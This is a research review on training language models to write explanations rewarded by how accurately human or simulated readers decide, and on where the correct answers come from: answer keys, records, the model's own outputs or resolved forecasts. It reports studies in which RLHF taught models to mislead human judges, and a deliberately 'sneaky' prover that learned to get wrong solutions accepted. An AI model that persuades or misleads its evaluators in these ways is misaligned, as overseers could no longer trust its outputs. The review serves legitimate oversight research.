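# Rewarding explanations by their readers' accuracy when right answers are scarce

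## Why does rewarding an explanation by its reader's accuracy require known answers?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, usually explain their answers, and people rely on these explanations when deciding whether to accept an answer or what to do about it. Developers can train a model to write better explanations by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. A reader-accuracy reward scores an explanation by how accurately people judge after reading it.

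Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, who trained a model this way to help people spot AI-written text, set the reward out with five symbols. There is a case *x*, such as a patient's file or a post of uncertain authorship. The model writes an explanation *e*. A reader sees both and takes an action *a*, for instance a diagnosis or a verdict of "machine-written". The world is in some state *y*, which the reader does not know at the time. Finally, a utility *U(a, y)* scores the action against the state. The reward for an explanation is the average utility of what its readers do:

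reward = Σₐ P(a | x, e) · U(a, y)

Here P(a | x, e) is the share of readers who take action *a* after reading *e*. If *U* is 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one, the sum is the share of readers who get the case right. We can estimate P(a | x, e) by recruiting readers, showing them the explanation and counting how many take each action, but these counts don't tell us the right answer *y*.

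The more common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards outputs that people like, so the only data it needs is people's opinions. A reader-accuracy reward compares readers' answers with the correct ones, so the correct answers must be known.

Training can make outputs more convincing without making them more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs, and paid people to judge the outputs under a time limit. After training, people's approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In one of the question-answering set-ups, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. The judges earned more for correct verdicts, so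 they had a reason to look carefully. But the model's training reward imitated human verdicts, including the mistaken ones. Wen and colleagues could detect this only because both datasets came with answers. Readers without a time limit had settled the passage questions, and each programming problem had its own tests.

People's reliance on a model is likewise easy to observe without known answers, but it is a poor guide to how well they decide. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations appeared to raise people's reliance on AI predictions but did not raise their average accuracy. An earlier fact-checking experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), found that people with model explanations worked faster than people with a search engine and were about as accurate, but relied too much on wrong explanations.

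### Ground truth, labels and scores

Ground truth is the actual state of affairs that makes a judgment right or wrong, such as whether a patient has a disease. A training program has no access to the ground truth, so it works from a label, the answer that someone recorded in its place, such as a pathology result in a file. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write *Y\** for the ground truth and *Y* for the label, and they criticize research on human decisions with AI support for routinely scoring people against *Y* as though it were *Y\**.

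Readers often hold a probability where the formula has an action. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number, and a proper scoring rule is one that nobody can beat on average by stating something other than the true probability. The Brier score is the best-known example. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If the true probability is *q* and someone states *p*, the expected Brier score is

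q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and the right-hand side is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Honesty is the best policy.

Plenty of reasonable-looking payment schemes lack this property. Wen and colleagues paid their programming judges $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence and $1 for a wrong one, $4 and $2 at 75% confidence, and $2 for admitting to 50%. A judge with no idea at all would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by telling the truth. (They did this on purpose, to discourage fence-sitting, and warn against treating the stated confidences as real probabilities.)

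*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) motivates a reward of this kind with the example of a doctor who reads a machine-written note about a patient. Suppose the doctor gives condition A a probability of 0.5 before reading, and the note raises it to 0.8.

| | A is present | A is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score before reading (0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score after reading (0.8) | 0.04 | 0.64 |
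| Reward: the fall in the score | +0.21 | −0.39 |

Without the label, even the sign of the reward is unknown. Under any strictly proper scoring rule (one where only reporting the true probability gives the best expected score), including the Brier score, moving the reader's probability of A from 0.5 to 0.8 improves the score if A is present and worsens it if A is absent.

Averaging over many patients does not remove the problem. If a fraction *q* of the patients who get such explanations really have A, the average reward is 0.6*q* − 0.39, which is positive only when *q* is above 0.65. Finding out what *q* is requires labels.

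Replacing *q* with the doctor's own final belief would reward persuasion. If *q* is set to her final belief of 0.8, the reward is +0.09, which is the square of the distance she moved. The reward equals this square whatever her starting and final beliefs are, so every explanation that shifts its reader in either direction earns a positive reward, and bigger shifts earn more. Using the model's own confidence in place of *q* is no better, because the reward is then highest when the reader ends up agreeing with the model.

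### A state of the world to be right about

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give the general theory behind this kind of reward. They treat an explanation as information that is valuable only insofar as it improves someone's decision. They define a decision task by the available actions, the possible states of the world, a utility for each combination of action and state, and a prior probability for each state. A use of explanations fits this definition only if a ground-truth state can be defined and the decision-maker is uncertain about it when deciding. Measuring how well anyone performs also requires labelled data.

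Being definable is a weaker requirement than being known. Whether a patient has a disease is definable even if nobody ever tests for it. Whether a city should build a bridge is not definable until somebody picks a state to stand for the answer, such as the final cost or the traffic in ten years. So some questions don't fit the framework, and even for those that do, the evaluator can't compute a reward if the answer is unknown.

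Guo and colleagues study explanations that are functions of the case and the model's prediction. They show that an ideal reasoner who already has both, and knows how they relate to the true state, gains nothing from the explanation. Any value it has therefore comes from how real readers fall short of that ideal, which nobody can determine from the explanation's text, and this helps explain why labels are so hard to do without. Guo and colleagues define an explanation's behavioural value as the average utility of people's decisions with the explanation minus the average without it, which can be negative.

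Their reanalysis of two older experiments found effects that are hard to predict from the explanations alone. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI's prediction raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words also raised it by about 7 (95% interval 3 to 10). In the other, people judged the sentiment of beer reviews, and giving them explanations for both possible labels lowered their accuracy by about 2 points. Both findings came from comparing people's judgments with an answer key.

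The theory also shows that the reward requires known answers whether it scores the reader's actions or their probabilities. Any utility function over actions has an equivalent proper scoring rule over beliefs, and both take the true state as an input.

### Four ways for the answer to be missing

Sometimes the state is well defined but lies in the future. A bank learns whether a borrower defaults long after the loan officer has read the explanation and made a decision. The formula still applies once the outcome is known, but training requires rewards sooner. Band and colleagues note that real-world rewards from decisions are difficult to obtain, and use existing sets of questions and answers instead.

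Waiting does not help when the decision prevents anyone from observing the right answer. Guerdan and colleagues give the standard example from criminal justice, where courts can observe re-arrest only among defendants whom a judge released on bail. Biopsies raise the same problem in medicine. In the version that Guo and colleagues work through, a doctor scores 1 for a biopsy on a patient with the disease, 0 for a biopsy on a patient without it, and a fixed amount in between for doing no biopsy, because nobody then learns whether the patient has the disease. The fixed amount keeps the utility computable, but it gives a doctor who misses the disease the same score as one who spares a healthy patient the procedure. Explanations add to the problem because they influence the decision, so those that lead doctors to skip biopsies also reduce the evidence on whether skipping was right.

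A decision can also change the answer. Suppose the doctor's 0.8 was a forecast that the patient would fall ill without treatment. She treats him and he stays well. If her forecast is scored against that outcome, a good explanation receives the −0.39 from the table. Guerdan and colleagues report earlier work in which models that ignored this effect systematically underestimated the risk for the people an intervention would have helped most. They also point out that laboratory studies of human decisions with AI often use tasks that avoid this problem, such as estimating the nutritional content of food, which stays the same whatever the participant says.

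Some recorded answers are wrong, and others are disputed by competent people. Hospitals record the cost of care, which model builders have used as the label for medical need. Courts record re-arrest, which is not the same as reoffending. Ratings of whether an online comment is "toxic" vary with who does the rating. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from research on child-welfare tools in which you imagine a model that predicts the recorded label perfectly and ask what would still worry you. In this case, explanations that let every reader predict the cost of care exactly would earn the maximum reward, but a hospital that used them to allocate treatment could still pass over sick people whose care had cost little.

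The same case can have these problems one after another. When a doctor sends a patient home without a biopsy, the right answer is hidden at first, and if symptoms appear three years later, it arrives late.

### The reader cannot check, or nobody can

Finally, an answer can be missing because the judgment is too hard for the person making it, and then it matters a great deal whether anyone else could make it.

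Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, set up the milder situation deliberately. They gave high-school graduates problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI's answer, and asked whether the answer was right. Half the answers were wrong, and most participants could not have solved the problems themselves. The researchers held the key. (The arrangement resembles "sandwiching", in which experts hold answers that the readers cannot verify.)

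People accepted 57.3% of the AI's answers whether they saw only the answer or also saw arguments for and against it. Without the answer key, the two-sided explanations would seem to have had no effect. Scored against the key, people who saw them accepted 67.7% of correct answers and 46.9% of wrong ones, compared with 60.4% and 54.2% for people who saw only the answer. Explanations that argued only in favour of the answer raised both figures, to 74.0% and 58.0%. Each condition had only 25 people and roughly 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a seven-point gap is about one standard error, and the benefit of two-sided explanations needs to be tested in a larger trial. But the readers could be scored even though they couldn't check the answers themselves. Where somebody can supply the missing labels, getting them is a matter of expense, and explanations can still be rewarded by their readers'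 accuracy.

It is harder to say how many questions nobody can answer. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama argue in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) that tasks spanning several fields are already too hard for even the best individual expert, though specialists might manage them by pooling what they know. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe a worse problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), where tasks lack clear criteria for success and human judgment on them is systematically flawed. Their main example is estimating how likely it is that a new AI system is not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Nobody can safely settle this by putting the system where it could do serious harm and watching. Researchers have to argue from indirect tests, and as systems advance, some of the arguments may become too hard for any human to follow.

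A panel of experts could still vote on such a question, and the vote could serve as a training label. Bowkis and colleagues caution against this with the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. A panel in 1880 would have confidently recorded the wrong answer, and an explanation that led its readers to doubt the aether would have lost reward. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that on tasks like these human approval does not indicate correctness, and that training on approval concentrates a model's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A reader-accuracy reward that uses such a panel's labels has the same problem, because it rewards explanations that lead readers to agree with the panel.

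## Where have existing training systems found their answers?

Developers who train models by rewarding them for their readers' accuracy have mostly avoided these problems by picking tasks whose answers somebody already has. They have built questions around known answers, used existing answer keys, used records of tests and decisions, or asked readers to predict what the model itself will do.

### Answers known by construction

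For their work on spotting AI-written text, Shu and colleagues collected 2,260 English Reddit posts of 50 to 250 words, all dated before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The language model GPT-5.4 summarized each post in a few sentences, then wrote a new post of the same length from the summary. Nobody had to judge which of the 4,520 texts were machine-written, because the researchers had generated half of them with the model and the other half predated ChatGPT.

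The date filter makes the labels reliable, but it removes every recent human post, and recent posts are the ones whose authorship people wonder about. The data also lacks posts that a person drafted and an AI polished, which may not be clearly human or AI.

The explanations are short lists of hints that begin "Look for" and never state a verdict. Three commercial models wrote the first batch. Over four months, 2,452 unpaid volunteers on a public research website made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 of the texts, with one of these explanations beside each text. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. They recognized 61.2% of the human posts but only 41.2% of the AI posts.

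Reinforcement learning produces far more explanations than volunteers could read, so Shu and colleagues trained a simulator on the volunteers' decisions. Given a post and an explanation, it outputs the probability that a person would answer "AI". On posts held back from training, it predicted 71.0% of individual decisions correctly, against an estimated ceiling of 72.9% for any predictor that doesn't know who is answering. A version given only the post predicted 60.8% correctly, so the full simulator had learned how people react to explanations as well as which posts confuse them.

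If *q* is the simulated probability of a correct verdict, the reward for an explanation is

reward = max(1 + log *q*, −5)

Suppose the simulator predicts that 90% of readers will answer "AI" after a certain explanation. If an AI wrote the post, *q* is 0.9 and the reward is +0.89. If a person wrote it, *q* is 0.1 and the reward is −1.30. The simulator's prediction is the same in both cases, so a simulated reader can replace the human reader, but calculating the reward still requires a label for who wrote the post.

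The logarithm also changes what an unsure model should do. If the model estimates a 60% chance that a post was machine-written, and the reward is the plain share of correct readers, it does best by convincing every reader that an AI wrote the post. With the logarithm, the expected reward is 1 + 0.6 log *s* + 0.4 log(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of readers who answer "AI". This is highest when *s* is 0.6, so the model does best when the split among its readers matches its own estimate. Shu and colleagues chose the logarithm mainly to penalize explanations that mislead nearly everyone, and they recommend comparing it with the plain share of correct readers.

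Shu and colleagues divided their data in a way that is encouraging for anyone with few right answers. They used most of the texts and all 21,263 decisions to fit the simulator, but needed no labels for this, since the simulator only predicts what people will say, right or wrong. (The website did show volunteers the right answer after each decision, which may have affected their later ones.) They needed labels for the reinforcement learning, which used another 1,130 texts, and for the final test on 678. In principle, then, researchers could collect reactions to explanations on questions that nobody has answered yet, and save the scarce labels for the reward. This would work only if people react to explanations of unanswered questions much as they do to explanations of answered ones, which Shu and colleagues had no reason to test.

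In the final test, 693 people, each randomly assigned to explanations from one of four training methods, made 7,455 decisions. All four methods started from the same open model, Qwen 3.6. The accuracies below are estimates that adjust for differences between participants and between texts.

| What the training rewarded | Labels used? | All posts | Human posts | AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by simulated people (HD-RL, the new method) | Yes | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
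| Correct decisions by a simulator fitted to a language model's answers | Yes | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| Correct verdicts by the model itself | Yes | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| Explanations that another model preferred | No | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

Labels were not enough. The model trained on its own verdicts got 85.7% of them right, but people who read its explanations did little better than chance. Data on real people's reactions added more than eight percentage points. The only method without labels came last, though the gap between it and the next two methods is within the margin of error. The model that picked the preferred explanations was strongly biased toward ones that pointed to human features, and chose them for 83.6% of the AI-written posts.

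The trial had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much the HD-RL explanations help compared with reading the post alone. The 51.3% comes from the earlier data collection, where people also saw explanations, so it can't substitute for such a group.

It is also unclear what the readers gained. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a hint can imply a verdict. One of their AI-written posts contains the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too". A hint to look for "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" suggests a machine wrote the post, while a hint to look for informal emotive language suggests a person did, and both hints fit that phrase. If the model usually identifies the writer correctly, readers who follow its hints will do well without learning anything about judging posts, and they will be wrong whenever the model is. A fifth group that received only the model's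 verdict would have helped to show whether the hints improved readers' judgment or just passed on the verdict.

### Answers from an existing key

Band and colleagues proposed a similar reward two years earlier and took their labels from TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions with answers. To base rewards on real decisions, they would have had to trace what people learn from a text through to their later choices.

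Their training turns each trivia question into a request for a paragraph on its topic. The model writes the paragraph and states how confident it is in its claims. A reader then sees the original question and the paragraph, and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, which is a strictly proper score. If the reader gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, the reward is −0.11, and at 5% it is −3.0.

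Band and colleagues trained without people, using two small models as the reader. One listed the answers that a paragraph proposed, and the other put a probability on each. Both learned to imitate forecasts by a larger language model. They argue that reading isn't fundamentally hard. If a paragraph gives the candidate answers with percentages, the reader only has to copy them out. That assumption is reasonable for trivia, especially as they told their human testers to ignore what they already knew. It would be a poor one for the Reddit posts, where training on a language model's reactions produced much worse explanations than training on people's.

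Before using any rewards, Band and colleagues taught the model to express confidence. They had it write many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model merged these into a summary whose stated confidence in each claim depended on how often the claim appeared. This stage needs almost no labels because the confidence comes from how consistent the model's paragraphs are. Adding the labelled stage improved accuracy and calibration. (Readers are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers they give a 70% probability turn out to be right.) The final model also left readers better calibrated than a model trained on the same trivia labels to be factually correct, and it was at least as accurate. Tests with human readers on TriviaQA confirmed this.

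The improvement carried over to subjects that the training labels did not cover. Band and colleagues tested the model on exam questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and on expert-written biomedical questions, and again found it better calibrated than the model trained for factual correctness. It also did well at writing biographies of 500 people, a task it had not been trained on, when a language model checked each claim against Wikipedia. The readers in these transfer tests were all simulated. The tests also relied on answer keys or reference texts, so they show transfer to unfamiliar questions but not to questions without answers.

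*LACIE* (2024) used TriviaQA for a simpler decision, whether a listener accepts or rejects the model's answer. Its training depends on whether the answer is right and whether a simulated listener accepts it. When people judged the answers, they accepted 47% fewer wrong ones and just as many correct ones.

School mathematics is the other popular source of answer keys. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and Chen (2024) used grade-school problems and a small model that checked solutions. They trained a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the checker would accept and a "sneaky" model to write incorrect solutions that the checker would accept. As training went on, people got better at checking the helpful model's solutions and worse at checking the sneaky model's. Without the answer key, both models would have had the same goal of getting their solutions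 accepted.

A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), divides the work between two models. One solves the problem and stays fixed, while the other learns to translate the solution into a form that is easier to check. This avoids the loss of accuracy that can come from training one model to do both, but the method has not yet been properly evaluated with human readers.

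In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), the model that writes the explanation receives both the question and its solution. Part of its reward is the probability that a student model assigns to this solution after reading the explanation. Another part discourages steps that would make no sense to a student who hasn't seen the solution. The method therefore needs the solution both to write the explanation and to score it.

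### Answers from recorded tests and decisions

*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) used labels from workplaces, so its tasks are closer to the decisions people want help with. In each task, somebody already has a recommendation, and the model searches a text for findings that the recommendation missed. For example, a doctor might have both a computer's reading of an X-ray and a radiologist's written report.

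The reward depends on an ideal reader. First, a language model lists the findings that occur in the texts, such as fluid around the lungs, and marks which texts contain each one. A statistical model then uses labelled cases to estimate how likely each outcome is, given the recommendation and any set of findings. The ideal reader knows these probabilities and always picks the best action. The model being trained earns a reward for findings that improve this reader's decision, scored against the case's label, and nothing for findings that don't occur in the text. If no finding would help, it earns the full reward for reporting none.

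The system uses the labels twice, first to fit the ideal reader's probabilities and then to score its decision. It doesn't use the reader's own reactions, which is the opposite of HD-RL.

| Task | Existing recommendation | Text searched | Label | Attainable accuracy without and with the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting heart problems | A computer's reading of a chest X-ray | Radiologist's report | Blood tests above a threshold | 81.9%, 83.9% |
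| Judging whether a chatbot's reply is toxic | Ratings by one demographic group | The conversation | Majority vote of all raters | 84.7%, 87.8% |
| Predicting whether a conference accepts a paper | A language model's verdict | Human reviews | The area chair's decision | 62.7%, 69.2% |

Of the three, the blood tests come closest to measuring the condition itself, but they still depend on a threshold set by convention. On one of the two tests, the threshold changes with age, so a reading of 1,000 is above it for a 75-year-old but below it for a 76-year-old. Guo and colleagues also kept only patients who had a relevant blood test during the same hospital visit. If doctors order these tests mostly when they suspect a heart problem, we can learn little from the data about patients who seemed fine.

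The other two labels are other people's judgments. One is the decision of an area chair, the researcher who decides on a paper after reading its reviews, so a reader can predict the decision perfectly and still be wrong about the paper. In the toxicity task, a rater who disagrees with the majority counts as mistaken. The recommendation in that task came from the largest demographic group in the data, Asian millennial women with at least a college degree, and the model learned to report what would bring their ratings closer to everyone's average.

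*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) moves further from factual answers by using records of people's taste. Its model explains which of two images people would prefer, and gets a higher reward if a second model, after reading the explanation, gives a higher probability to the image people preferred.

Guo and colleagues tested the toxicity findings on 232 people, who judged 28 conversations each and earned ten cents for every answer that matched the majority vote. Accuracy was 60.9% with the findings and 49.8% without them. It was 48.2% when people instead saw the prediction of a model trained directly on the labels, even though this prediction would have helped an ideal reader most. As with the Reddit posts, a system that had the answer did not necessarily help people reach it.

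Yet the low accuracy without findings is strange. Everyone in the study also saw the demographic group's rating, which matches the majority vote in about 85% of the test conversations. Anyone who copied that rating should have scored far above 50%. Perhaps the conversations in the study were unusually hard, or people disregarded the rating. The eleven-point gain is substantial either way, but I wouldn't expect the same gain on ordinary conversations.

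Two physicians tested the medical findings on a smaller scale, discussing six patients between them. They mostly agreed with the findings, but one noticed that the model had missed a patient's history of heart trouble. For the papers, the reader was another language model, whose accuracy rose from 76.6% to 78.9% when it saw the findings as well as the full reviews.

### Answers from running the model

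Labels are nearly unlimited when readers have to predict what a model will do, because developers can find the answer by running the model.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to give more honest accounts of their reasoning. They added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. A second model read the first model's reasoning and predicted what it would answer without the cue. The training favoured reasoning that led to correct predictions. The second model improved by about 35 points on a score that balances catching the cue's influence against false alarms. When the altered questions were more varied, its accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The training also didn't carry over to cues that argue against an answer.

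The label here is the model's own answer, whether or not it is correct. A model that defers to professors can keep doing so, as long as it states this in its reasoning.

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked a model to describe how it handles certain kinds of request, and rewarded descriptions that matched its actual responses. Another model's success at predicting refusals from these descriptions rose from 36% to 92%. A program can't simply look up whether a description matches a response, so a jury of language models decided.

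Their second experiment had a cleaner label. They trained a model to imitate flips of named coins, each with its own bias, and then to state the biases. The reward depended on how well a stated bias predicted the model's own flips. For ten coins whose biases it had not been trained to state, its answers matched the true biases almost as well as those of a model trained on the true biases of the other coins (R² of 0.63 against 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match). This worked because the model had already learned to imitate the coins. If its flips had been wrong, the reward would have taught it to report the wrong biases.

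Pres and colleagues also trained the model to change its behaviour to fit its descriptions. This cut its failure rate on a test of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%. It also means a prediction can become correct because training has changed the answer.

A model's own answers can serve as labels even for questions that nobody can answer. Developers can always get a model's estimate of the chance that a new AI system has a hidden objective, and can reward explanations that help readers predict that estimate. The estimate might still be wrong, even if readers predict it correctly.

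### What the choice of tasks leaves untested

All these labels were on file before the training began or took a computer moments to produce. They were also easier to obtain than human readers' decisions. In HD-RL, the decisions took four months to collect, while the labels came with the texts. Most of the labels are beyond serious dispute, except for the toxicity votes, the acceptance decisions, the image preferences and some of the jury's verdicts.

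Because the answers were already known, the experiments could not show how well training works when the reward arrives months after the explanation, by which time developers may have replaced the model that wrote it. A reader's decision also could not change the label, whereas a doctor's decision to treat a patient can. The answer keys for trivia and school mathematics contain fairly few errors, so training had few chances to reward explanations for leading readers to a wrong answer that the key marked as correct.

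Another gap concerns questions that the model itself cannot answer. When Shu and colleagues used a language model in place of their volunteers, it identified 76.4% of the texts correctly, compared with the volunteers' 51.3%, so much of an explanation's task was to pass on information that a model already had. On questions that the model can answer no better than its readers, a good explanation has to leave them suitably unsure. The scores that Band and colleagues used reward this, and they found well-calibrated doubt on trivia that their small model often got wrong. But the answers to the trivia were known, and could be used to teach the model how much doubt was right.

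## Can a system wait for events to resolve, or train on past ones?

Forecasting questions have clear answers, but only after a wait. Nobody knows today whether a central bank will cut interest rates next spring, but by summer nearly everyone will agree on whether it did. Forecasters use "resolution" to mean both the moment a question receives its official answer and the procedure that determines that answer. Few resolutions are disputed.

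To train on such questions, developers can either collect forecasts now and reward them once the results are in, or run a backtest, which uses questions that have already resolved and withholds everything published after the question date.

### Filling in the reward the next day

In *FutureWorld* (2026), Han, Zhang and colleagues built a system that waits for events to resolve. Every day it collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be 84–85°F. It filters out questions that are unverifiable, unimportant or unsafe to publish, then picks 500 of the remaining 2,000 or so, spread across different subjects.

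At 20:00 the model in training gets the questions. It must search the web at least once for each before giving a probability. It makes four separate attempts per question, and the system stores every attempt in full, including its searches and final probability. At 20:30 the next day, the system fetches the outcomes, fills in the missing rewards and updates the model. The reward is the negative Brier score, and an attempt without a valid probability earns −1, the lowest possible reward.

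Han and colleagues ran this for eight days with three small open models. They then tested the original models and every daily version on the same 500 new questions on the same day. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved with more days of training. The trained models also did better on questions with several options or a numerical answer, although they had not been trained on either type.

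Over five days of observation, about 36% of the system's questions had no retrievable outcome at 20:30, because a website was late to publish or organizers had postponed or cancelled the event. Han and colleagues discarded these questions, and they acknowledge that some of the outcomes could have become available on later days.

The loop works because the wait for results is short. Even so, each evening's forecasts go out half an hour before the previous evening's results come in, so the model is always one update behind. If the questions took a year to resolve, the model would wait a year for its first update. After that, hundreds of daily updates would separate each forecast from its reward, so the rewards would be for text the model might no longer write.

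### Hiding the outcome from the model

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) avoided waiting for events to resolve by running a backtest. Their system takes news articles published up to a past date and uses them to write a question about what happened next. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, has no access to the forecasts and uses later news to record whether the event took place. The system drops any question that it cannot settle with high confidence.

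This produced 5,120 training questions with dates from July 2024 to January 2025 and horizons of a few days to several weeks. For each question, the model being trained, Qwen3-32B, read only articles from before the question's date and made four forecasts. Each forecast's reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, as in Band and colleagues' trivia training. The training method compared each reward with the average of the four and made the better forecasts more likely.

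Turtel and colleagues tested the result on 500 further questions of their own and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. All the test questions dated from February 2025 or later.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus questions | Brier score, generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.198 |
| Qwen3-235B, seven times larger, no forecasting training | 0.211 | 0.226 |

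Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so the model had almost no skill before training. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model improved its Metaculus score only to 0.239, so the gain from training did not come from averaging out random errors. Training also halved the model's calibration error on those questions.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for its own evidence, unlike the model in the previous experiment, which did not choose what to read. They used 2,113 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events, and dated each one 7 to 90 days before it resolved. They kept only those whose market price on that date implied a probability between 10% and 90%. In up to ten steps, the model could run three web searches, open pages and fetch financial data, with filters meant to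 block information from after the question's date. It then submitted a probability and received a reward of one minus the Brier score.

After training, the model answered nearly every question, up from 79%. It made 2.25 search attempts per question instead of 3.8, and its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 new questions it scored 0.254 (lower is better), marginally ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and further ahead of three other commercial models. All five did worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time, though Afifi and colleagues present the result as beating the frontier. The market's own prices scored about 0.19. The training made the model cheaper than its rivals, but did not make its forecasts accurate enough to rely on.

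### When a reader makes the forecast

All three systems reward the model's own forecast. To reward an explanation instead, developers would show it to a reader, store the reader's probability, and score that probability when the outcome arrives. The scoring rule would stay the same, but at least one person would have to read every stored attempt. FutureWorld's 500 questions, with four attempts each, would produce 2,000 explanations a night. The volunteers who read hints about Reddit posts for Shu and colleagues made 21,263 decisions in four months. At one reader per explanation, that many decisions would cover fewer than eleven nights.

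A model could also earn this reward without explaining anything. If it states its forecast and readers copy it, their score equals the model's, so training improves only the forecast. If the model can look up betting markets, it doesn't need to forecast either. Afifi and colleagues found that every model they tested moved its forecast close to the market price when it could see that price, and that none reliably beat the market. The explanation "Polymarket gives this 62%" would therefore help most readers forecast well but teach them nothing about the event. Afifi and colleagues hid the prices for this reason, while Han and colleagues left prediction markets open to search.

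Rewards based on single outcomes are also very noisy. Suppose an event has a true probability of 40%, and four explanations lead their readers to estimate it at 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. The table shows each explanation's reward (the negative Brier score) minus the average of the four.

| Reader's forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.175 | +0.125 | +0.005 |
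| 40% | −0.045 | +0.055 | +0.015 |
| 50% | +0.065 | −0.035 | +0.005 |
| 60% | +0.155 | −0.145 | −0.025 |

Whichever way the event goes, one of the two extreme explanations earns the highest reward. The best explanation earns more only on average, and its lead is roughly a tenth the size of the swings in reward. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point out that many important events also have few similar events to average over, since a country might elect a president only once every four years. They warn that a model that trains too long on raw outcomes drifts toward forecasts near 0% and 100%.

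Human readers also add noise. Two people can read the same explanation and give the event probabilities of 40% and 55% because they started with different beliefs. Showing each explanation to more people averages out these differences, but not the luck in the event itself.

### Readers who remember what happened

A backtest needs forecasters who don't know the outcome. A model can roughly meet this requirement because its knowledge stops at its training cutoff (the date of its most recent training data). People can't, since someone recruited in 2026 to forecast the 2024 US presidential election already knows who won. Every explanation would leave her equally certain and earn the same reward, so the model writing the explanations would learn nothing.

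Vague memories are worse, because an explanation can then earn its reward by jogging them. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) show that if a partial memory moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way from what it would have been without the memory to the actual outcome, the Brier score shrinks to (1 − *w*)² of what it was. Suppose a person with no memory of an event that happened would give it 40%, for a score of 0.36. If a vague memory moves her halfway to certainty, to 70%, her score drops to 0.09, a quarter of what it was. Zhang and Stadie derived this for language models, but the algebra is the same for people.

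Asking about events that haven't happened yet removes the problem, though developers then have to wait for the outcomes. They can shorten the wait by choosing questions that resolve within days, as FutureWorld does. But predicting tomorrow's temperature or pork price gives a model little practice at explaining how a new law might affect employment over three years.

Another option is to use past events that hardly anyone remembers. Lee and colleagues suggest this for models, whose recall is patchy, and give the example of asking which of two research ideas performed better on a benchmark. In an experiment they cite, models without special training did no better than guessing, even with knowledge of the papers. A model trained on 7,000 such pairs picked the better idea in 77% of 1,500 later cases. Few people would remember these results either, which developers could check by asking some people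 the questions without showing them an explanation. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established whether practice on such events improves forecasting in general.

Obscure questions also tend to be odd. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined a dataset of questions written from news reports after the fact. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues subjectively estimate that over 90% of the dataset was like this. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right by exploiting shortcuts. A model rewarded on such questions could learn to teach its readers these shortcuts, and the readers would then do badly on real forecasts.

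The remaining option is to use a model in place of human readers. Researchers could fit a simulated reader to real people's reactions, as Shu and colleagues did, and they can collect those reactions without right answers. In forecasting, they could ask people about events that haven't resolved yet, so that nobody can remember the outcomes, and then use the simulated reader on past questions with known outcomes. This assumes that people would react the same way to both kinds of question, and that the model behind the simulated reader wasn't trained on the past outcomes.

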